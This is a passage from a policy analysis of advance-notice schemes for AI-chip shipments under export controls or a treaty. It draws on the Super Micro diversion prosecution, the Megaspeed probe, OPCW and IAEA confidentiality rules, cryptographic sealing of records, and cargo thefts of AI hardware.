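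The prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which press reports often give as the value of the whole scheme. The prosecutors put known diversions at $510 million or more between late April and mid-May 2025.

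Sun's conviction supports only part of this account, and prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

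If the allegations are correct, a truthful notice would have named China as the final destination, and American officials could have stopped the servers before they left, so nobody in the scheme would have filed one. Prosecutors say the defendants gave the manufacturer false documents naming the buyer as the final user, so even a notice its compliance staff filed in good faith would have contained the same false information.

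Such a notice would probably have passed most checks. The buyer received the servers, so its report would have matched the sender's, including the serial numbers. An inspector in the United States, or at the buyer's warehouse on delivery day, would have found genuine equipment. The shipments from the United States should also have required an ordinary export filing, which names the final recipient, so the scheme apparently got past one form of advance notice.

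No one would have filed a notice for the last leg, to China. Without one, officials in Washington could not have told whether the servers had been shipped or were still in a warehouse. If a customs officer had opened one of the unmarked boxes, the missing notice would have been a breach, but the missing licence already was one. A notice rule would have helped more in a country with no licensing rule of its own for re-exports to China.

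Officials could have learned most by adding up the notices. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which need roughly 80 megawatts to run. Officials could have asked where the buyer had that much power. If the buyer answered that the servers were in storage, they could have asked why it kept buying equipment that loses value every month. This check doesn't depend on early notice, although after the spring of 2025, notices delayed by even a few weeks would have come too late for $510 million of servers.

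Prosecutors in this case say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas, first for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025 and later for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and the two men used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Counting boxes and reading labels is therefore not enough, and inspectors would have to switch on a sample of servers and read the serial numbers electronically from the chips.

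Other prosecutions involve similar alleged routes through a third country. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship to China through Thailand. An honest seller in that position would file a notice for a sale to Thailand, and officials would need some other reason to doubt it.

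### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, is a different kind of test because nobody has established that it did anything wrong. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that American authorities suspect it of helping Chinese companies obtain advanced Nvidia chips or use them through data centers abroad, but have disclosed no charges.

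The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June, Commerce officers visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

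Truthful notices would have given the investigators a list of shipments to Megaspeed, with dates and quantities, as soon as they opened the case. They could have started counting the chips without waiting for Nvidia's records. But the request also covered indirect sales. If a server maker bought the chips from Nvidia and resold them, the investigators would have needed the server maker's notice too, and a way to link the two notices by serial number.

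What else officials could have learned from the notices depends on which suspicion, if either, is correct. If chips went on to China, the notices for the original sales would have reported the delivery accurately but named the wrong final user, and nobody would have filed a notice for the last leg. If Chinese companies only rented the chips, every shipping notice could have been accurate, and officials would have to examine the customer list instead.

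### Finding enough inspectors

BIS already checks some buyers abroad, but in these two cases the checks came late. The Super Micro indictment gives dollar figures only for diversions that had ended by mid-May 2025, and Sun allegedly helped stage the replicas for the Commerce inspection that December. Officers visited Megaspeed the year after the investigation began. There may have been good reasons for the delay, since investigators often avoid alerting a suspect, but inspectors using a 30-day notice would have to work much faster.

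BIS also has more to do than it had then, because its November rule added licences and customer checks. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) objects that the rule does not establish how much diversion additional licensing would prevent, compared with better enforcement of the controls BIS already had. The same objection applies to notices, because BIS will gain little from a longer list of doubtful buyers if it cannot visit the ones it already knows about.

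The government emphasises prosecutions when it describes its enforcement. In November it cited 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations and an 18-fold increase in export-control penalties over the previous administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Those numbers suggest that BIS and the Justice Department are pursuing more and larger cases, but they don't show how many warehouses officers can visit in a month. Some of the 17 defendants may also be acquitted.

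The 60 inspectors in the example can be compared with the number of officers BIS can send abroad for a notice scheme and the number of checks each can finish in a year. The officers who now make those checks also examine other buyers and other goods, so they could spend only part of their time on chips. They also depend on the host government. BIS visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement, and it could not count on the same help in every country at two weeks' notice. An international inspectorate with a treaty right of entry would have an advantage in gaining access, although it would first have to hire and train inspectors.

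## What a notice reveals to competitors and governments

An official checking a chip notice needs to know the buyer, seller, delivery site, quantity and date. Companies try to keep those details from competitors, and governments may want to keep them from rival states. US law normally keeps such records confidential, but in November 2026 a US House committee published the names of Chinese companies seeking Nvidia and AMD accelerators, with the number of chips for each.

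### Estimating a data center from its deliveries

Suppose a cloud company is filling a new data center in Finland whose size it has not announced. The server supplier gives 30 days' notice of each weekly delivery, and a rival has obtained the notices. The rival knows that each rack holds 72 accelerators and assumes that a rack and its cooling need 150 kilowatts.

| Weeks | Racks per week | Total racks by the end | Total accelerators | Power needed |
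|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 40 | 2,880 | 6 MW |
| 5 to 8 | 20 | 120 | 8,640 | 18 MW |
| 9 to 12 | 30 | 240 | 17,280 | 36 MW |

The rival can treat these totals as a minimum and estimate the site's final size from old notices for the company's earlier data centers. If those sites received 20% to 30% of their racks in the first 12 weeks, the Finnish site, filling at the same pace, would end up with 800 to 1,200 racks, or 57,600 to 86,400 accelerators and 120 to 180 megawatts.

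The rival can make this estimate on the day of the eighth delivery, when only 120 racks have arrived, because the supplier has already filed notices for the next four weeks. The estimate could be wrong if, for example, some racks are going on to another site. But it is good enough for the rival to start offering customers in the region cheaper long-term contracts before the new site fills up.

Sorting the same notices by supplier instead of by site shows each supplier's customers and share of the market. The notices also allow an early estimate of revenue, since 1,000 racks at $3 million each represent $3 billion in sales. An official who saw every notice could estimate a chip company's quarterly sales before its shareholders did, and might be tempted to trade on that information. An unfamiliar model number would reveal an unannounced product, and the first large deliveries would suggest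 its launch date. Hardware websites have found unreleased graphics cards this way in Indian shipping records for years.

A government could track the growth of another country's computing power by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips delivered there. Some of that openness may be a goal of a chip treaty, because a country is more likely to accept limits if it can see what its rivals have. However, notices of international shipments would expose some countries much more than others. The United Arab Emirates would have to reveal nearly all its accelerators because it imports them, whereas the accelerators Huawei makes for sale inside China would not appear in the notices.

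### Who gets to read the notices

A supplier's own government already has much of the information in a notice from customs filings, licence applications and monthly reports. A treaty body would hold the notices of every supplier in every member country, and its staff would come from many of those countries. A rival state could pass what it learned to its own chip companies or military planners. Making the notices public would irreversibly give the information to every competitor and government.

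Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW routinely gives all parties each other's annual declarations, including the details of every Schedule 1 transfer. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* does limit the organisation to requiring the minimum information it needs for its work. The annex also bars it from publishing a country's information without that country's consent, apart from general information and releases under agreed procedures. If a chip treaty copied the sharing rule, every member would receive a yearly list of the others' purchases.

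The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, according to how much damage a leak could do. The country that supplies the information chooses the level. The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2019) lists a detailed record of customers and the quantities sold to them as an example of what might be Highly Protected. Such a record often stays at the company's site, and inspectors can read it only there. A file of chip notices would be the same kind of record, but it would have to be kept at the treaty body's headquarters for anyone to match the notices. A higher level brings stricter handling, but it does not prevent any sharing with other governments that the Convention requires.

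OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the ban on disclosing what they learned continues after that. A government gets at least 30 days' warning before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on its territory. If an employee leaks information, the Director-General can impose penalties and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. The OPCW is not liable, so a company whose launch plans had leaked could not recover its losses from the organisation.

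The OPCW (2008) handbook supplement also set out a cautious delivery procedure, in which an accredited diplomat would make an appointment and hand confidential documents in person to two members of staff. It discouraged email, post, couriers and ordinary fax. With 630 chip notices and amendments a day, governments would need to send them electronically. The OPCW now has a secure system for sending documents electronically, which had 126 active users from 66 countries at the end of 2024.

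### How well international secrecy has held

Governments made ten recorded errors in handling OPCW confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before, a drop the OPCW links to training. These small totals exclude leaks nobody noticed and don't measure the harm done. The OPCW also reports frequent, sophisticated cyberattacks aimed at its staff, and any central store of shipping schedules would face the same danger.

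Eight countries have declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and the OPCW still calls one of them "a State Party" because that country asked it to treat its name as Highly Protected. Outside experts widely identify the country as South Korea. Similarly, a chip treaty could keep a buyer's name out of every document and still not hide who the buyer is, if everyone in the industry can guess.

The IAEA shares less with other governments. Under its model safeguards agreement, it must protect commercial and industrial secrets and may not pass a country's information to another state. It can give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work. It can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the board and the countries concerned agree. A supplier of AI chips would probably prefer this to the chemical rule, because its customer list would not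 go to every member country by default.

The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran often reach the press on the day member states receive them. Journalists have much less interest in advance notice of an ordinary fuel shipment, but these leaks suggest that information becomes hard to protect once dozens of governments have a copy, particularly when some of them would benefit from leaking it.

### American secrecy rules and their exceptions

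American law exempts exporters' declarations from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that the exemption would be "contrary to the national interest", according to a court opinion on Justia that cites the statute. An older law gave export licence records similar protection. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), which quotes that law, the D.C. Circuit let the Commerce Department withhold licensing records that a research group had requested.

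Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act now governs these records. It covers licence applications, information that companies supply under reporting requirements, and information that the government obtains under an international agreement. It would probably cover chip notices filed with BIS too, including notices under a treaty. The Secretary of Commerce can still release the information in the national interest.

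The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can also demand the records, but the committee may not disclose confidential ones unless the full committee determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.

Business information that companies give the government under the Chemical Weapons Convention has somewhat stronger protection. The U.S. Code exempts it from freedom-of-information requests, though the government can share it with the OPCW and other parties. Congressional committees can also obtain it, but under the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, they may disclose it only where the law requires or authorises them to. An executive agency that wants to release it in the national interest must normally notify the company first, so that the company has time to object. Section 1761(h) does not require a congressional committee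 to warn a chip company before disclosing its information.

### The House committee's release

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell accelerators to China. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act.

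The press release describes the decision as Mast's and doesn't mention a committee vote. But the accompanying statement, quoted in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), attributes the national-interest finding to the committee, which must make it under section 1761(h).

Competitors could learn about each other's sales and about Chinese demand from the records. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, so Nvidia and AMD each now know their share of the approved sales to one of China's largest buyers. Under the other approvals, Alibaba could buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. For Huawei, the most useful figure may be the 3.4 million chips requested, which is more than four times the number of accelerators it was estimated to have made in 2025. That figure could overstate demand, because several intermediaries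 may have requested chips for the same customer, and buyers who expect refusals may ask for more than they need.

The approvals were also a poor guide to deliveries. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that "very few" H200s had reached China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Nvidia said the approvals had "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. An advance notice would reveal more because the supplier files it only when a particular shipment is about to leave.

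Publication also let outsiders check the applications. According to the committee, they all described the risk of diversion as low. RedState, a conservative news site, reports that Nvidia applied in April to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState used research by *The New York Times* and a business-intelligence company to link the buyer to relatives of a former chief executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. An official processing hundreds of notices a day could miss such a lead, though a family connection doesn't prove that anyone planned to divert chips.

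Kessler had said in July that his department had already provided a confidential list. The records therefore seem to have stayed private while the department and Congress both held them, until the committee chose to publish them. Companies were less at risk from careless handling than from a lawful political decision to publish, which better data security cannot prevent.

If section 1761(h) also applied to the notices Congress would receive under Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, a committee could publish a buyer's plans before the sale.

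### Shipment records already on sale

Companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius already sell searchable customs and shipping records from many countries to anyone who subscribes. A record may include the sender, the recipient, a description of the goods, the weight and sometimes the price. Competitors use these databases to find each other's suppliers, and journalists use them to follow suspicious goods. In 2024, Bloomberg used records from ImportGenius and another database to trace about 1,100 Dell AI servers that an Indian drug company had shipped to Russia.

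Whether a shipment appears in public trade data depends on what each country releases and how the goods travel. The United States releases cargo manifests for ships, although a company can ask customs officials to hide its name. It does not release them for aircraft or trucks, and in 2020 a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Panjiva, a trade-data company, to get the aircraft manifests. A rack of AI servers that flies from Taiwan to Texas or crosses from Mexico by truck is therefore unlikely to appear in the American data.

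This weakens the case for treating every chip shipment as a secret, since a rival can already buy records of some of them. But the databases omit many shipments and describe goods that have already moved, while the rival in the Finnish example knew about every delivery a month ahead. An authority could make a leak much less valuable by shortening the notice period from 30 days to two, although its inspectors would then have less time to travel.

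### Removing details from the notice

Price is the easiest detail to leave out of a notice. Officials don't need it to count chips, match two reports or find a warehouse, and a competitor could use it to undercut the seller. Leaving it out does deprive officials of one warning sign, because a buyer who pays far above the market price may be planning to resell the chips where they are banned. Officials could still ask for the invoice when something else looked wrong.

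Buyers' names are harder to remove. A government could replace each name with a code number and keep the key to the codes. The treaty body could still match the two reports of a shipment by reference number. But if a buyer keeps the same code, a rival who sees the notices may recognise the buyer from its purchases, since few companies can take 30 racks a week in Finland. If the code changes with every shipment, the treaty body can no longer add up what one buyer has acquired. Adding up purchases was the check most likely to raise questions about the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers.

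Inspectors need the address as well, at least for the shipments they visit. If the treaty body had to ask a government for it each time, the government would know which shipment was about to be inspected and could delay its answer until the racks had left. A short deadline would help, as would treating a late answer as a breach.

### Limiting access and publishing totals

An authority can instead collect the full notice and limit who sees each part. An employee who matches quantities needs only the reference numbers and the two counts, and an inspector needs only the address and contents of the shipments on that week's list. A few analysts would need to see all of one buyer's purchases, and the authority could log every search they made. These limits have little effect on matching or inspection, but they slow down anyone looking for connections across several buyers, who must first ask for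 wider access. They also give no protection if a legislature or court can demand the whole file.

The authority can publish totals, as the OPCW does with chemical transfers. This doesn't affect matching or inspection if the authority keeps the individual notices, but a total that covers too few companies can reveal what one of them bought. If only two companies bought accelerators in Finland in a quarter and the published figure is 1,000 racks, the company that bought 300 can work out that the other bought 700. To prevent this, the authority could combine Finland's figure with those of its neighbours or delay publication until more companies had bought chips there.

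Totals can be enough for a political debate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* accompanied a release of combined licensing figures for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In the committee's later *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, its then chairman criticised BIS for approving more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted companies. He could make that argument without telling AMD how much Nvidia had sold to Tencent, but nobody could have used a total to investigate a particular buyer such as New Century Lettall.

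### Sealed records

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The supplier writes the notice, adds a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint:

fingerprint = hash(notice, random number)

The supplier calculates a fingerprint from the notice and a random number, and gives the authority only the fingerprint, so the authority can't read the notice. If the authority later challenges the shipment, the supplier hands over the notice and the random number, and the authority repeats the calculation. If the supplier has changed even one digit, the fingerprints won't match.

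Without the random number, a rival could try every plausible notice until one produced the same fingerprint. Five suppliers, 200 buyers, 1,000 possible quantities and 365 dates give only 365 million combinations, which a single gaming GPU could test in about a second. Adding a 256-bit random number creates too many combinations for any computer to test.

Officials can also match sealed records. The supplier sends the random number to the recipient with the shipping documents, and the recipient uses it to seal its own report. If both entered the same facts in the same format, the fingerprints match. But a fingerprint does not show how close two reports are. If the supplier reports 720 chips, the fingerprints will fail to match whether the recipient reports 719 or zero, and also if one side writes "Ltd" and the other "Limited". The two sides could seal the quantity, model and recipient separately,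 using a different random number for each entry, so that officials would know which one to ask about. At the 5.8% error rate assumed earlier, officials would still have to open about 2,600 of 45,000 records to resolve honest mistakes.

Another kind of commitment allows addition. In a Pedersen commitment, the supplier seals a quantity *q* with a random number *r* by calculating:

commitment = g^q × h^r

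The authority publishes *g* and *h*, and everyone does the arithmetic in a very large number system where nobody can feasibly calculate *q* from them. Multiplying commitments adds the quantities inside them. If a buyer has sealed deliveries of 10, 20 and 30 racks, the authority can multiply the three commitments and ask the buyer to open only the result, which proves a total of 60. Each entry also needs a proof that it isn't negative, or the buyer could seal a false delivery of minus 20 racks and bring the total down to 40. The authority would still need to know which deliveries belonged to the same buyer.

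Sealing the records requires more inspection. The authority can still pick 5% of them at random and demand that suppliers open them before packing, which gives the same 64% chance as before of catching at least one of 20 false notices in 45,000. But it can't check sealed names against a list of suspects or inspect large consignments more often than small ones. Leaving unsealed whether a consignment holds more than 100 chips would recover most of the benefit of targeted inspection and reveal little about any one buyer.

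It may work best for companies to file readable notices with their own government and sealed copies with the treaty body. The government could screen names and add up purchases, while the treaty body opened a random sample to check that the government was honest. Refusing to open a record, or claiming to have lost the random number needed to open it, would have to count as a violation. Otherwise a smuggler could seal a false notice and claim to have lost the number whenever someone asked for it.

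### The companies' objection

A chip company can reasonably object that notices would reveal its customer list, sales and product plans to people who have no obligation to it. The usual reply is that suppliers already keep this data. Nvidia has to know where to send its racks, and the Commerce Department has asked it for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Suppliers using the November exemption for American companies abroad already send BIS a monthly list of each shipment.

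That reply addresses a complaint about paperwork but not one about secrecy. Nvidia and AMD each have records of only their own sales. A central file would combine those records with every cloud company's purchases, so one leak could expose the whole market.

Some suppliers already see the plans of customers who compete with each other. TSMC must know roughly how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD each expect to sell. Its customers accept this partly because TSMC would lose business if it passed one company's plans to another. A government or treaty body has no customers to lose, and the OPCW is exempt from liability for leaks by its employees. Companies would have more reason to trust a chip authority if the treaty required it to compensate them when its staff leaked their notices.

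## The risk that shipping schedules help thieves and saboteurs

Thieves who see an advance notice learn about goods they can still steal. Suppose a plant in Guadalajara, Mexico, gives notice on 11 May that it will send ten racks worth $30 million to a data center in Texas on 10 June. Anyone who reads the notice that day has a month to recruit a driver and find a buyer. If the plant instead reported the shipment on 1 July, thieves would learn of it only after the racks were inside a guarded building.

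Late reports can still help thieves if deliveries follow a pattern. If racks have left a plant on each of the last eight Tuesdays, thieves can reasonably guess that more will leave next Tuesday. But they can't tell from that pattern how many racks a truck will carry, which could be one in one week and ten the next.

### How nuclear transport protects its schedules

More than half of the thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material recorded in the IAEA's incident database since 1995 happened during transport, according to Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*. In its guidance on transport security, the IAEA advises governments to give the detailed schedule and route only to people who need them, and to vary times and routes where possible. The shipper still tells the recipient when and where to expect the material, and notifies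 the authorities.

The precautions depend on the material. The 20 tonnes of Korean reactor fuel in the earlier example would fall into Category III, the lowest of the IAEA's three security categories. Ordinary commercial carriers normally move such material, and the guidance accepts that they must pass on some details, for example to book a ferry.

The United States has stricter rules for spent fuel, the highly radioactive fuel removed from a reactor. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule in eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of irradiated reactor fuel in transit*, the shipper must notify the NRC, the governor of every state on the route and any participating Native American tribe whose reservation the fuel will cross.

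If a truck will enter Nebraska on 10 June, the shipper must either get written notice to the governor's office by 3 June or post it by 31 May. The notice names the shipper, carrier, recipient and roads, but the dates and times go in a separate enclosure. Everyone who receives the dates and times must keep them secret until at least 20 June, ten days after the truck enters the state. If the truck is one of a related series, they must stay secret until ten days after the last truck has entered.

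Nebraska's officials can use the schedule to arrange a police escort. Publishing it on 3 June would not improve that protection and would give potential attackers a week to plan.

The series rule would suit accelerators, because a data center may receive racks every week for months. In the Finnish example, the dates of the first deliveries would stay secret until ten days after the last racks arrived. Officials could use the notices throughout, but outsiders could not work out the delivery pattern while thieves could still use it.

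Spent fuel shipments are protected by armed escorts, continuous tracking and a device that can immobilise the truck, as well as by secrecy. Shipments of computer equipment worth several million dollars often travel as ordinary freight with no special security, so a leaked schedule could do more damage.

### Thefts of AI hardware

Verisk CargoNet, which collects theft reports from the United States and Canada, puts cargo losses at $718.9 million for the first nine months of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier, even though the number of incidents fell by a quarter to 2,072 (Guthrie, *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses*). *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts losses for all of 2025 at $725 million.

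Recent figures may still rise. CargoNet first estimated losses for the third quarter of 2025 at $111.9 million, according to The Trucker's *Organized crime drives surge in high-value cargo theft*, and has since raised the estimate to $205.1 million.

Computers and accessories accounted for only 20 of 547 incidents in the third quarter of 2026, down from 24 a year earlier. But thieves are choosing more valuable loads of all kinds. Land Line's *Don't be a turkey* reports 19 documented thefts of at least $1 million in that quarter, up from nine.

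Overhaul, a freight-monitoring company, estimates that thieves took more than $150 million of AI equipment in 2026, according to Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses*. It also claims that thefts of more than $30 million happen every week. The figures conflict, since five such thefts would already reach $150 million. Overhaul also sells theft protection, so its total is best treated as a rough guide.

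On 29 August 2026, a truck posing as a food carrier collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, and disappeared on the way to Texas. The load was worth $11.4 million, or $1.9 million per pallet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*. By comparison, two pallets of gaming cards that vanished from a Brazilian airport were worth about $235,000 each.

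Export controls make stolen AI hardware unusually profitable. Most stolen goods sell at a steep discount, but an Nvidia DGX B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the United States sells for more than $1.1 million in China, according to *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* in Tom's Hardware. The chair of the American branch of the Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry group, estimates that six or seven in ten stolen shipments of all kinds end up overseas. Investigators suspect some stolen data-center equipment goes to China but have not publicly established where individual loads went.

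Some thieves use force. *WIRED* reported that drivers in California had rammed two escort cars so that the trucks those cars were guarding could get away. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes two similar attacks, on loads worth $13 million and $10 million. Both accounts rely on Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective, and may describe the same attacks, although they give different destinations. Five police agencies could not confirm *WIRED*'s account, but two freight-security specialists did.

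### How thieves find the right truck

Thieves more often get a load by deception. A shipper typically pays a broker, who hires a trucking company. Thieves who break into a broker's or trucking company's online account can read cargo lists and schedules and then pose as that company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. CargoNet found that thieves also tricked staff into revealing which broker and trucking company had a load and whom to contact at each. They could then use those names over the phone to send the driver to a false address.

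Insiders are another source of information about shipments. Brazilian police suspect three airport workers of taking the gaming cards, including one whose job was to check and release goods. The pallets disappeared the day after the airport authorised their release.

Other thieves still guess which trailers hold chips. In one case, they broke into two trailers with Nvidia and PlusAI logos and found 20 tons of sand, according to *US$11.4 Million Worth Of NVIDIA Hardware Reportedly Vanished In California*. CargoNet's head of operations, Keith Lewis, says the groups causing the largest losses are trying to identify the right shipment, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet releases Q2 cargo theft report to highlight rising financial losses*. Chip notices would help both kinds of thieves find the chips.

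### How much risk a notice would add

Many people already know about a delivery before it leaves. Suppose 30 people at the seller, broker, trucking company, warehouse and buyer know the schedule, and a notice scheme adds 10 officials in two governments and a treaty body. If each person were equally likely to leak the schedule, the risk of a leak would rise by a third.

The larger danger is that a central database would collect schedules now scattered among many companies. The worked example had 7,500 ten-rack consignments a year, each worth about $30 million. With 30 days' notice, the database would list about 616 future consignments at any time, worth $18.5 billion, compared with about 41, worth $1.2 billion, with two days' notice. Thieves who copied the database once would learn much less under the shorter period. If they had lasting access, they would eventually see every consignment under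 either rule, but two days would leave them little time to prepare.

A database of shipment notices would be an attractive target, though investigators attribute the thefts above to hacked freight accounts, false carriers and insiders, not to government records. Thieves who read a notice would still need a way to take the load. The notice doesn't need to name the broker, trucking company or driver, the details thieves use for impersonation, but they could look for those elsewhere once they knew which load they wanted.

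The total loss would probably be small compared with the value of the trade. If leaked notices doubled losses from Overhaul's figure of $150 million, the extra loss would be about $17 for each of the 8.6 million accelerators estimated for 2025. That is still several times the estimated filing cost of less than $3 per chip.

Thefts on this scale would also add little to smuggling. At $3 million a rack, $150 million in thefts would amount to 50 racks. Even if all were GB300 racks, they would have the computing power of about 12,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The stronger reasons to protect schedules are the danger to drivers and escorts, and the size of a single loss for a small company.

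### Tampering on the way

A saboteur or spy who tampers with a server wants it to arrive. A 2010 document leaked by Edward Snowden describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed surveillance devices and sent it on. If someone did this to a server, the sender's and recipient's reports would still match, including the serial numbers.

The buyer's name matters more than the value of the load to an intruder who wants to get into a particular data center. The intruder may work for a government. If a treaty gave every member the notices in advance, an intelligence service could learn the buyer's name and the shipment date without hacking. Withholding individual notices from other member governments, as the IAEA does, would protect against this better than withholding them only from the public.

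The IAEA tells nuclear carriers to inspect the vehicle before departure, after every stop and on arrival. Seals help, but most reveal an intrusion only when someone checks them. Server buyers could do the same checks and also compare the hardware and its built-in software with the manufacturer's records. An accurate departure time would help them decide which shipments to check more closely, such as a truck that took three days to make a one-day trip.

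### Making the notice less useful to thieves

The authority can withhold or delay some details, but officials may need them for the four purposes of a notice: inspection, matching, making an unannounced shipment a breach, and leaving a record.

| Change | What thieves could still learn from a leaked notice | Job it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week window instead of a date | The load, both addresses and the approximate date | Inspection; also breach and record, to a lesser extent |
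| No route or carrier | The load, both addresses and the date | Breach, slightly |
| Confirmation on arrival | Everything in the original notice | None, unless it replaces the recipient's advance notice |
| Publication after a delay | Everything, if they get into the database | None |

If thieves know only that ten racks will leave between 1 and 14 June, they may have to watch the plant for two weeks. Inspectors would have the same problem, so the sender could give them the exact date two days ahead, but only for consignments the inspectors had chosen to inspect. A separate rule in the eCFR already requires American spent-fuel shippers to phone the NRC at least two days before departure, again two hours before, and once the fuel arrives. If inspectors examined 5% of chip consignments, the exact dates of the other 95% would not enter the database in advance. But a dishonest sender would have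 two days' warning of an inspection.

A date window also makes it easier to use one notice twice. A smuggler could announce ten racks and send two identical shipments of ten within the two-week window. An officer who stopped either truck would find a valid notice, unless the notice listed serial numbers. The record would also be weaker, because the sender would have committed to a two-week period rather than a day.

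Little would be lost by leaving the road route out of a notice for AI chips. Governors need the route for spent fuel because their police help protect the truck, but a chip inspector needs only the address where workers pack or unpack the racks. Without the route, customs officers would have less time to look for an unannounced truck at a particular crossing, although they would still get the ordinary customs filing shortly before it arrived.

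Thieves may be able to guess the route without a schedule. BSI, which analyses supply-chain risks, names two highways that connect Guadalajara's state, Jalisco, to the US border. It reports that gangs there jam tracking signals, overpower escorts and remove drivers.

Hiding the contents of shipments would not help much either. Fortune (2015) described thieves using freight websites that did not list what was in each load. They identified valuable loads by high insurance requirements, two-driver teams or origin in a technology district. Every shipment in a database of accelerators would be valuable, so leaving out the quantity would hide only which loads were worth the most.

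Confirmation on arrival would reveal a theft sooner, though it would not prevent one. Oakland police received the report of the missing Nvidia pallets 15 days after the truck left. If the buyer had to report a missing shipment within a day of its expected arrival, police could start looking while the load might still be in the country. Buyers' reports would still be needed for shipments with tracking devices, because thieves appear to have faked the location of one of the hijacked loads.

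Confirmation would also strengthen matching, as long as the recipient scans the equipment. But if it replaced the recipient's advance notice, inspectors would no longer know when to watch the unpacking. With a two-week window, the buyer would still need the exact date from the seller. Otherwise, nobody would notice that the truck was missing until the window had closed.

Delaying publication keeps the schedule from the public without affecting any of the four jobs, because officials still receive the full notice on time. Journalists and researchers would have to wait to check it, under the NRC's series rule possibly until a data center was full. Thieves who broke into the database could still read the schedule. Sealed notices would prevent that, but officials could then read only the ones they asked senders to open.

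## Reporting shipments in groups, and tracking chips after delivery

One report can cover many shipments if the authority accepts less detail or later reporting. The authority can also track chips after delivery, which a shipping notice alone doesn't allow. Other treaties and export rules already use several of these methods.

We can compare them using the earlier example of 6 million accelerators crossing one border in 45,000 consignments, 7,500 of them large and 37,500 small. We also assume that 300 companies in 20 countries send the chips to 200 large buyers and 7,800 small ones, since nobody publishes the number of senders or buyers. Each small buyer would then receive about five consignments a year.

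### Quarterly reports

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which many countries have accepted on top of their basic safeguards agreements, requires periodic reports on nuclear equipment exports. Under Articles 2 and 3 of the model text, a government lists its exports of items such as reactor pumps and centrifuge parts, with the quantity, date and intended place of use for each. It sends the list within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The importing government confirms an entry only if the IAEA asks.

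If 20 governments reported chip exports this way, the authority would receive 80 reports a year. The reports would still contain 45,000 entries, because the protocol lists many exports in one filing without adding them up. Each export can therefore be matched individually. Governments that sent only totals would run into the problem that makes most of the OPCW's yearly figures for less dangerous chemicals disagree.

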